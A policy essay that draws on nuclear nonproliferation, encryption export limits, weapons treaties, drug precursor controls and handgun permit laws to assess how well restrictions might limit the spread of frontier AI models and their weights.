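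India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but a government determined to build a bomb can stay outside the treaty or leave it first.

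### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Comparing members with non-members doesn't show how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because countries chose whether to join. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons gave up nothing by joining and got help with reactors. Another country might have wanted a bomb, joined under pressure from its allies and found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. The treaty restrained only the second country, but both appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons. They are hard to tell apart because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

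CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There are so few nuclear programmes that changing the dates or classification of a handful can alter a study's conclusion.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, or about a sixth as high.

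Matching can account only for things that researchers can measure, not for a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their analysis the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever fully isolate the treaty's effect. The result is good evidence that the treaty helped, though the true effect could be much smaller than the sixfold difference suggests.

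### Why sanctions looked useless

Selection can also hide a policy's success. After the US imposed sanctions on countries with active weapons programmes, the countries backed down in only three of 22 cases (14%). But the 22 cases exclude any government that never started a programme because it feared sanctions. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, where you can learn little from counting tickets about the drivers who slowed down because they feared getting one.

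Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this hidden effect in data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller found that countries that depended heavily on US trade, aid or protection then became less likely to start programmes, while other countries changed less, as would be expected if the threat worked. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, and neither depended much on the US.

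Sanctions stopped only a few programmes that were already under way, including those of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries had started before the new sanctions laws, so they hadn't expected serious punishment, and they gave in when the US threatened to withdraw support on which their security depended. Countries that started later expected sanctions and had decided to go ahead anyway.

Fuhrmann objects that the NPT came into force in 1970, only a few years before the sanctions laws, so the treaty could explain a general fall in proliferation after 1976. Miller accounted for whether each country had ratified it and still found the same pattern, but the treaty might also have changed the behaviour of countries that hadn't joined. Julia Macdonald adds in the same roundtable that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed at about the same time. Miller's comparison between dependent and independent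 countries partly answers both objections, since neither the treaty nor the group's export controls would obviously have affected US dependents most.

The data also stop in 2000. Syria later built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Syria depended little on the US, so this is consistent with Miller's explanation, but it also shows that sanctions work best against countries with close ties to the country imposing them.

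### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

The treaty's offer of civilian technology could defeat its purpose if reactors and training help a country build a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries receiving more sensitive help, such as enrichment technology, were more likely to acquire weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig describe work by Brown and Kaplow, who concluded that the IAEA's technical cooperation programmes make proliferation more likely.

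These studies have the opposite selection problem from the treaty studies. A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for nuclear help, so some recipients would have started weapons programmes without it. Fuhrmann and Kroenig adjusted for measurable causes such as wealth and military rivalry, but they could not adjust for ambitions that governments kept secret.

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring about energy programmes as a whole, finding that countries with them were no more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. An energy programme attracts inspectors and spies and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the research, declassified US intelligence assessments were less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country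 was using an energy programme as cover.

The findings are compatible because civilian help can bring a country closer to a bomb while also making its progress easier to see. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the most dangerous to share because they produce fissile material. An ordinary power reactor under inspection helps a country much less toward a bomb.

### Collusion between rivals

Sanctions and inspections need powerful countries to enforce them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the US and the Soviet Union enforced them together, although they were enemies, because each stood to lose if nuclear weapons spread, even to its own allies.

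If the US had let West Germany and Japan build bombs, the Soviet Union would probably have responded by arming some of its own allies. Neither side would have gained much advantage, but both would have lost influence over countries that no longer needed their protection. The superpowers were therefore better off enforcing nonproliferation on everyone. Coercing the whole world would have taken too many resources, however, so they also needed a bargain that most countries would accept voluntarily. On this account, the NPT's promises of peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament made nonproliferation easier to enforce.

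To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman examined the treaty's negotiation and compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join it or broke its rules. In the roundtable, Coe reports that from the mid-1960s the US opposed nuclear weapons in every country it suspected was interested in them or able to build them, including countries that never started a programme. If the theory is right, nonproliferation has prevented much more than many statistical studies suggest.

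Enforcement still weakened when other goals took priority. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the US needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets and paid less attention to Pakistan's bomb. *A subtle call to greatness* also questions how much the regime depended on two superpowers. During the Cold War, countries that refused to join could escape pressure from one superpower by turning to the other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US could press them harder, and in 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely.

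In both accounts, nonproliferation depended on powerful countries that wanted to remain powerful. This suggests that a lasting restriction on AI would probably require the US and China to care more about keeping the number of frontier developers small than about the benefits of sharing the technology with their allies. It also suggests that the US and China would keep the technology.

### South Africa, North Korea and the Khan network

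Restriction failed to keep South Africa from building nuclear weapons, but the country later became a rare success for nonproliferation. It built six bombs from uranium it had enriched itself, despite US sanctions. The government then dismantled them around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993, after which inspectors checked its account. When it disarmed, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed.

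North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. Under a 1994 deal with the US, North Korea froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the US accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006.

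Inspectors had found the problem fourteen years before the test, but the governments that could have punished North Korea feared a war that would devastate South Korea, and sanctions had little effect on such an isolated country. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions are more likely to work if the target can count on prompt and meaningful relief when it complies. He suggests export credits, clearer rules for companies that want to resume trade, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. These measures might have given North Korea more reason to keep the 1994 deal, although we can't know whether it would ever have given up its programme for good.

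Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how one insider could get around supplier agreements. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build its bomb. From the late 1980s his network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network bought parts from companies in several countries and had some made in Malaysia. In October 2003, officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television a few months later.

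Libya bought thousands of parts and a bomb design from Khan, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran, another of his customers, eventually built large plants based on the stolen designs. Secret information spread easily, but turning it into fissile material still took engineers, precision manufacturing and years of trial and error.

### Keeping existing weapons under control

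Countries that kept nuclear weapons also tried to make accidents and unauthorised launches less likely. The Kennedy administration started fitting US warheads in Europe with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent the weapon from exploding without a code. The locks made a warhead much harder to use for a soldier or an ally who seized it. Other nuclear powers were slower to adopt such protection. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had relied on a key like one for a bicycle lock until it retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998.

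When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and its remaining stores had poorly paid guards. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar set up a US-funded programme that paid for better fences, locks and accounting at Russian sites and for the destruction of missiles and bombers. By the end of 1996, the three other countries had sent all their warheads to Russia. In 1994 the US also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for more than twenty bombs by the IAEA's measure. This work made Russia a more reliable owner of nuclear weapons, but it also kept others from acquiring them, much as guarding AI model weights would keep others from acquiring the models.

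Even well-guarded weapons came close to causing disaster. In January 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A US weapons engineer later concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In November 1979 US warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded an exercise scenario into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five US missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In 2007 a US crew flew six nuclear cruise missiles across the country without knowing that the warheads were real, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed they were missing.

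In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the US record with nuclear weapons to see whether skilled, disciplined organisations could prevent accidents. Some researchers think they can, through training, a strong safety culture and backup systems. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that one failure quickly sets off another. Sagan had expected the record to support the first view, but it mostly supported Perrow's.

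Sagan found that backups could cause accidents. The US kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its radar base at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could check whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, or if one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, which might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

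During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and triggered a sabotage alarm at several bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also found that organisations learn less from such incidents than they should. To protect their careers, officers may classify an embarrassing report or blame a junior operator instead of the system. Even excellent staff have these incentives, so a merged AI project with the best engineers and several layers of protection could have the same problem, especially if secrecy kept outsiders from examining its mistakes.

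No accident has yet caused a nuclear explosion, but that doesn't show that the risk was small. A critic of Sagan could reasonably say that the safety systems worked, since a switch prevented a detonation at Goldsboro and Petrov ignored the alarm. In some cases, though, the last protection was a single component or one person's judgement.

### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

The case for restriction depends on the assumption that each extra nuclear power adds risk. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, rejected this assumption in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Leaders start conventional wars because they think they can win without unbearable losses, and they are often wrong. With nuclear weapons, even a reckless leader can see that attacking a rival might lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities. The rival needs only a few warheads that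 would survive a first strike, even if its arsenal is smaller. Waltz therefore thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war rarer, though he didn't want a rapid one.

In terms of the basic formula, Waltz argued that adding actors could lower each one's chance of causing a catastrophe. If doubling the number of nuclear powers from nine to eighteen halved each country's yearly risk, the total risk would stay about the same. It would fall if deterrence cut each country's risk by more than half.

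Sagan answered that armed forces, rather than perfectly rational states, handle nuclear weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it finishes its own arsenal, or may keep weapons where an enemy can easily destroy them because this suits their routines. New nuclear powers often have little money for safety, may be unable to test their designs openly, and may be so close to an enemy that they have only minutes to check a warning. The US nearly had serious accidents despite its wealth and experience, so Sagan saw no reason to expect newcomers to do better.

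In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-controlled territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for about two months. Sagan took the war as evidence that nuclear weapons had not prevented war, and that Pakistan's army had felt safe enough to start one. Waltz replied that the fighting had stayed small because both sides had the bomb. The war fits both theories, since nobody knows what would have happened without nuclear weapons.

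The long peace between nuclear powers is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3.7% a year, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of avoiding one for the eighty years since 1945. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but we can't use it to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

Sagan has the better evidence on accidents, because documents show specific failures and each new arsenal adds opportunities for more. Waltz's argument is strongest for deliberate war between governments. It applies poorly to the misuse of AI, because deterrence requires an attacker who can be identified and who fears punishment. A terrorist who uses a downloaded model to make a virus may be impossible to identify and unafraid of punishment.

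### The strain on the regime by 2026

The number of nuclear powers hasn't risen since 2006, but some of the arrangements that kept it low have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump didn't take up the offer and said he wanted a broader arrangement that included China. US officials have also accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume US tests.

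These limits applied to countries that already had weapons, so losing them doesn't directly create a new nuclear power. But the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing rivalry is weakening the cooperation that nonproliferation depends on. China and Russia have expanded and modernised their nuclear forces, and the US has approved a nearly $2 trillion modernisation programme. The Quincy Institute expects this to put more pressure on other countries to seek their own weapons. If Coe and Vaynman are right that superpower collusion held the system together, the decline of that collusion is more worrying than any single failure.

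Some of the pressure comes from US allies. Dalton reports that officials, politicians and analysts in capitals including Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing "friendly" proliferation, in which allies would get their own bombs. Allied governments have reason to wonder whether the US would still defend them. Miller was less alarmed in 2024. Such doubts go back to the start of the Cold War, and the US has usually dealt with them through both reassurance and pressure. He thought it could still persuade Japan and South Korea to stay non-nuclear because it provides much of their security.

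Miller was more worried about Iran, where the US has no alliance to withdraw and must rely on economic pressure. A 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the US abandoned it in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. Miller warned that Iran might try to build a bomb, believing the US and Israel wouldn't go to war to stop it.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that just before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then cut back its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the material was. Bombing can destroy an enrichment plant, but people will still know how to build another, and the uranium may survive too.

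### Which of these conditions AI shares

Nuclear nonproliferation has had three advantages: it could focus on a scarce material, plants that are hard to hide, and a small number of suppliers. How much AI governance shares these advantages depends heavily on whether an actor wants to build a frontier model or run a finished one.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Building a frontier model | Running a finished model |
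| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Many thousands of advanced chips | Far fewer chips and a copy of the weights |
| Visible plant | Reactors and large enrichment plants | Very large data centres | Rented servers or, for some models, a home computer |
| Few suppliers | A limited group of exporting countries | A handful of companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Anyone with a copy of open weights |

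Frontier training looks most like the nuclear case. A few companies control the hardest steps in making advanced chips, as a few countries once controlled enrichment technology. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is also difficult to hide. Chip export controls rely on both facts.

Even here, the comparison with AI has limits. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far uranium has been enriched, but no comparable test distinguishes harmless chips from dangerous ones, since the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for cyberattacks. A bomb also still needs about as much fissile material as it did decades ago, while Toner points out that a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach.

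Finished models are much harder to control. Khan could copy centrifuge designs, but each customer still had to build the machines and run them for years. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product and can copy it with almost no effort. Guarding weights is therefore more like guarding assembled bombs that a thief could duplicate, and it can't contain a model once its weights are public.

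Demand for AI is also stronger than demand for nuclear weapons. Many countries decided that nuclear weapons were too expensive or would make them less safe, and they could have nuclear electricity without building bombs. AI is useful to almost every government and company, and the most valuable models are often the most dangerous. The NPT could offer reactors in exchange for giving up bombs. A similar bargain for AI could offer access to closed models in exchange for not building or publishing powerful ones, but countries would have to trust the remaining developers not to cut them off.

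Finally, the NPT restrains governments, which have territory to inspect and trade to lose. Most of the successful sanctions Miller identifies worked because the target depended on the US. Similar pressure could work on a company that needs US chips or customers, and perhaps on a country with a national AI project. It would have little effect on a small group that had already downloaded a model.

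## Controls on encryption, pathogens and drug precursors

Fissile material is scarce and hard to make, which helped nuclear nonproliferation. Governments have also tried to control things that people can copy or make much more easily. In the 1990s the US limited exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and drug laws restrict sales of precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

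### Export limits on strong encryption

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. A 128-bit key has too many for any computer to try.

For most of the 1990s, the US treated encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, with some exceptions for banks and US-controlled firms abroad. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home.

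The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn from export licence applications what companies were building. The government didn't expect to stop strong encryption for good, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose some of their ability to read foreign messages.

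Code was hard to keep inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version.

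Many foreign companies didn't need American code. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US, up 22% from a year and a half earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, but an appendix lists the products so that others can check the count.

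Some foreign companies profited from the controls. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It later won half the European market, and encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue.

But Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 government study which found that US software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged US companies from making general-purpose software more secure. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the limits probably did slow the everyday use of strong encryption. They were much less of an obstacle to a foreign government or a careful criminal, who could look for something better.

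The US gave up the limits in stages. In 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer agreed to develop a way of recovering the keys, which would help the authorities read messages. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government dropped the key-recovery condition later that year. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism.

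In May 1999 a federal appeals court had also ruled against the controls, finding that requiring a licence to export encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Other courts had seen such code more as a tool than as speech. A US ban on publishing AI model weights could face a similar challenge, although it is harder to argue that weights express an idea, because they are billions of numbers rather than readable code.

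Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export ciphers in 2015, after the rules had ended. Researchers found that year that an attacker positioned between a site and a browser could trick them into using one. More than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to one such attack, FREAK, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack, Logjam, which initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular domains. Americans were at risk too, although the government had never limited the encryption they could use.

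### Two weapons treaties, one with inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The US and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The final treaty, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but no inspectors check whether they comply.

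The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1989 the director of one facility defected to the UK. US and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, kept denying that it existed.

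Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the same officers in charge. Talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials have doubts. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a large drug and biotechnology industry has facilities and expertise that could also be used in a weapons programme.

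Without inspections, honest members can't prove their innocence either. The US ended its offensive programme in 1969, but until 1971 some of its agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to break the treaty, but the treaty gave the Soviets no way to check the claim.

Foreign funding did more than the treaty's text to open up the civilian part of the programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US and the European Union paid to convert many of its facilities to legitimate work, which also gave foreigners access to them. Almost nothing from the programme seems to have spread to other countries.

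The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles and open relevant chemical plants to inspection. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The US was the last country to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023.

Inspectors can still miss what a government hides. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. The investigators could at least collect evidence and name who was responsible.

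The contrast between the treaties probably exaggerates what inspections alone can do. An army that wants to use chemical weapons in a war needs tonnes of them, which inspectors can find and count. A biological programme can keep much of its capacity in reserve, as the Soviet Union did with at least seven plants on standby to start production if a major war seemed likely. Inspectors would have had a more difficult job there, although regular visits to dozens of facilities would have made the programme much harder to hide.

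### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Both treaties bind governments, but small groups can also try to make these weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties by 1995, and that it spent millions of dollars on weapons.

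The cult's biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. It had trouble getting the right material, partly because it feared the police could trace an order from a collection that supplies laboratories, and it probably never obtained a dangerous strain. The head of the programme had studied virology at PhD level but lacked practical experience with bacteria, and Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed at a later step even with better material.

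Its chemical programme was deadlier. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed cult members, including some on death row. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

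If that is right, an AI model that only repeats published information would have helped Aum's biologists less than an experienced colleague would have. A model that could coach them through practical work would be more dangerous. But they would still have needed the material, so controls on it, such as licensing pathogen laboratories, remain useful even when knowledge spreads.

The police missed several chances to stop the cult. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, then started again in 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground.

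*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that several prominent Americans later predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared had happened by 2019. This could be because such weapons are hard to make, because controls on materials worked, or because few groups tried. Aum's case can't settle the question, since the group was very unusual and often careless.

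### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The effects of controls are better measured for drug precursors, because researchers can use prices and hospital records. In mid-1995 the US government shut down suppliers diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia measured the effects using California data in *The War on Drugs* (2009).

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
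| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Hospital admissions for cocaine and heroin didn't change, so a general decline in drug use probably doesn't explain the fall in methamphetamine use, and users don't seem to have switched to those drugs.

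A control can be worthwhile even if the disruption it causes is short. As a rough illustration, if hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the shortage would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

The small number of suppliers made such a large shock possible. Only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the cold-medicine ingredients that meth producers used, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. But producers could find other sources or change their methods.

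How easily producers can switch chemicals or move seems to explain much of the variation in the effects of precursor controls. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 effective. The effects on methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years. A 1989 US law disrupted the heroin supply for two to five years, and the effects of a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine lasted at least seven. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine producers and can't move as easily.

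The longest-lasting effects need confirmation. If the 2006 rule cut cocaine production, cocaine should also have become scarcer in other countries that import it from South America. Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking whether it did.

### Fewer laboratories, larger producers

From 2004, US states restricted pharmacy sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no change in the drug's price or in how much people used.

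Imported methamphetamine replaced lost US production. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues describe, found that the controls more than doubled production costs in the US. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, imports' share of methamphetamine rose from 40% to between 60% and 75%. The switch to Mexican supply prevented 62% to 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused.

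Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels now make methamphetamine with chemicals from companies in China, according to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025). The Congressional Research Service (2026) also describes China as a primary supplier of the precursors. In US federal cases, methamphetamine from street-level dealers averaged 91.3% purity, according to Caulkins's *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* (2025). Purity was about the same before the 1995 shortage.

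The state laws therefore reduced the number of producers without reducing the total supply. Having fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and contaminated houses, but the producers that gained business were larger, richer and beyond the reach of state police. The basic formula leaves out this effect because it treats the remaining producers as unchanged when one is removed, although they can expand if people still want the product.

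### How published model weights compare

| Controlled item | Cost of another copy | Substitutes | Suppliers | Can outsiders see violations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Many foreign products | Hundreds of companies | Publication yes, private use rarely |
| Biological weapons | Low for a skilled team with a dangerous strain | Other weapons | Few groups with both material and skill | Rarely, because civilian work looks similar |
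| Methamphetamine precursors | Producers must keep buying | Other chemicals, or imported drugs | A handful of factories in the 1990s | Often, because large sales leave records |
| Published model weights | Almost nothing | Other open models | Few developers near the frontier | Publication yes, private use rarely |

Published model weights are most like PGP. A sudden crackdown on them would achieve much less than the 1995 crackdown on methamphetamine precursors did, because drug producers use up their chemicals and have to buy more, while anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it.

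Controls on unpublished model weights are more like the controls on ephedrine factories. Hundreds of companies could write good encryption software, but only a few can train a frontier model, so controls on weights have a better chance of delaying their spread. The delay lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If the US stopped its own companies from publishing while foreign ones continued, it could lose customers, as it did to Brokat, without keeping the capability from anyone.

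An international agreement not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be easier to monitor than the Biological Weapons Convention, since publication happens in the open. But by the time anyone noticed a violation, thousands of people might have copies. An agreement not to train or use such models in secret would be much more like the Convention, and would need inspections that members couldn't easily evade.

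The harm from restricting a model also depends on what the model does. Encryption mainly protects people, so limiting it left ordinary users less secure. Withholding a model that finds software flaws could also leave them less secure.

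## What licensing did to safety and to the number of licensees

Drug laws and arms treaties mostly try to keep something away from everyone who might misuse it, whereas a licensing law lets approved people have it. Licensing keeps out the unfit and makes the others more careful, but it also protects existing licensees from new competitors. That protection could make them more cautious, because they have a valuable position to lose, or more careless, because their customers have nowhere else to go.

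In the basic formula, this protection lowers n whether or not the excluded actors were dangerous. Most studies measure only the combined result of all three effects, so separating them takes some inference.

### Permits to buy a handgun

Some US states require handgun buyers to get a permit first. Connecticut extended this rule to all handgun sales in October 1995. Buyers had to pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training, and the minimum age rose from 18 to 21. In August 2007, Missouri repealed a 1921 law that had required handgun buyers to get a permit from their sheriff.

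Rudolph, Stuart, Vernick and colleagues (2015) estimated the effect in Connecticut with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states whose homicide rate had closely followed Connecticut's before the law. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had 40% fewer firearm homicides than this average, while killings by other means showed no similar fall. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, notes that a simpler, unweighted comparison showed a smaller fall.

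Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) estimated that Missouri's repeal raised firearm homicides by 23% using death certificates up to 2010, or by 16% using police data up to 2012. When McCourt, Crifasi, Stuart and colleagues (2020) reanalysed both states with data up to 2017, the estimated fall in Connecticut shrank to 28% and the estimated rise in Missouri grew to 47%. The direction of the effects seems more reliable than their size. Webster and Vernick worked on all three studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

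The law that repealed Missouri's permits also gave people more freedom to use force in self-defence. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms* compares suicides among young people in Missouri with a synthetic control. Among young adults, suicides without guns were higher in Missouri than in the synthetic control from 2006, the year before the repeal. Something else may have been getting worse in Missouri, and in a simple before-and-after comparison its effect would have looked like an effect of the repeal.

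*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, a 2024 study of many states, also links permit laws to fewer firearm homicides. It warns that states where killings are already rare or falling may be more likely to pass such laws, so the study can't establish that the laws caused the difference. The evidence from Connecticut and Missouri partly addresses this problem, because gun deaths moved in opposite directions after the two states changed their laws in opposite ways, but two states are a small sample.

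Guns also cross state borders. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, which uses data from 2000 to 2019, links permit requirements to fewer gun deaths both in the states that have them and in neighbouring states. If that link is causal, the Connecticut study may underestimate the law's effect, because its synthetic control consisted mostly of neighbouring Rhode Island, where the law may also have reduced deaths.

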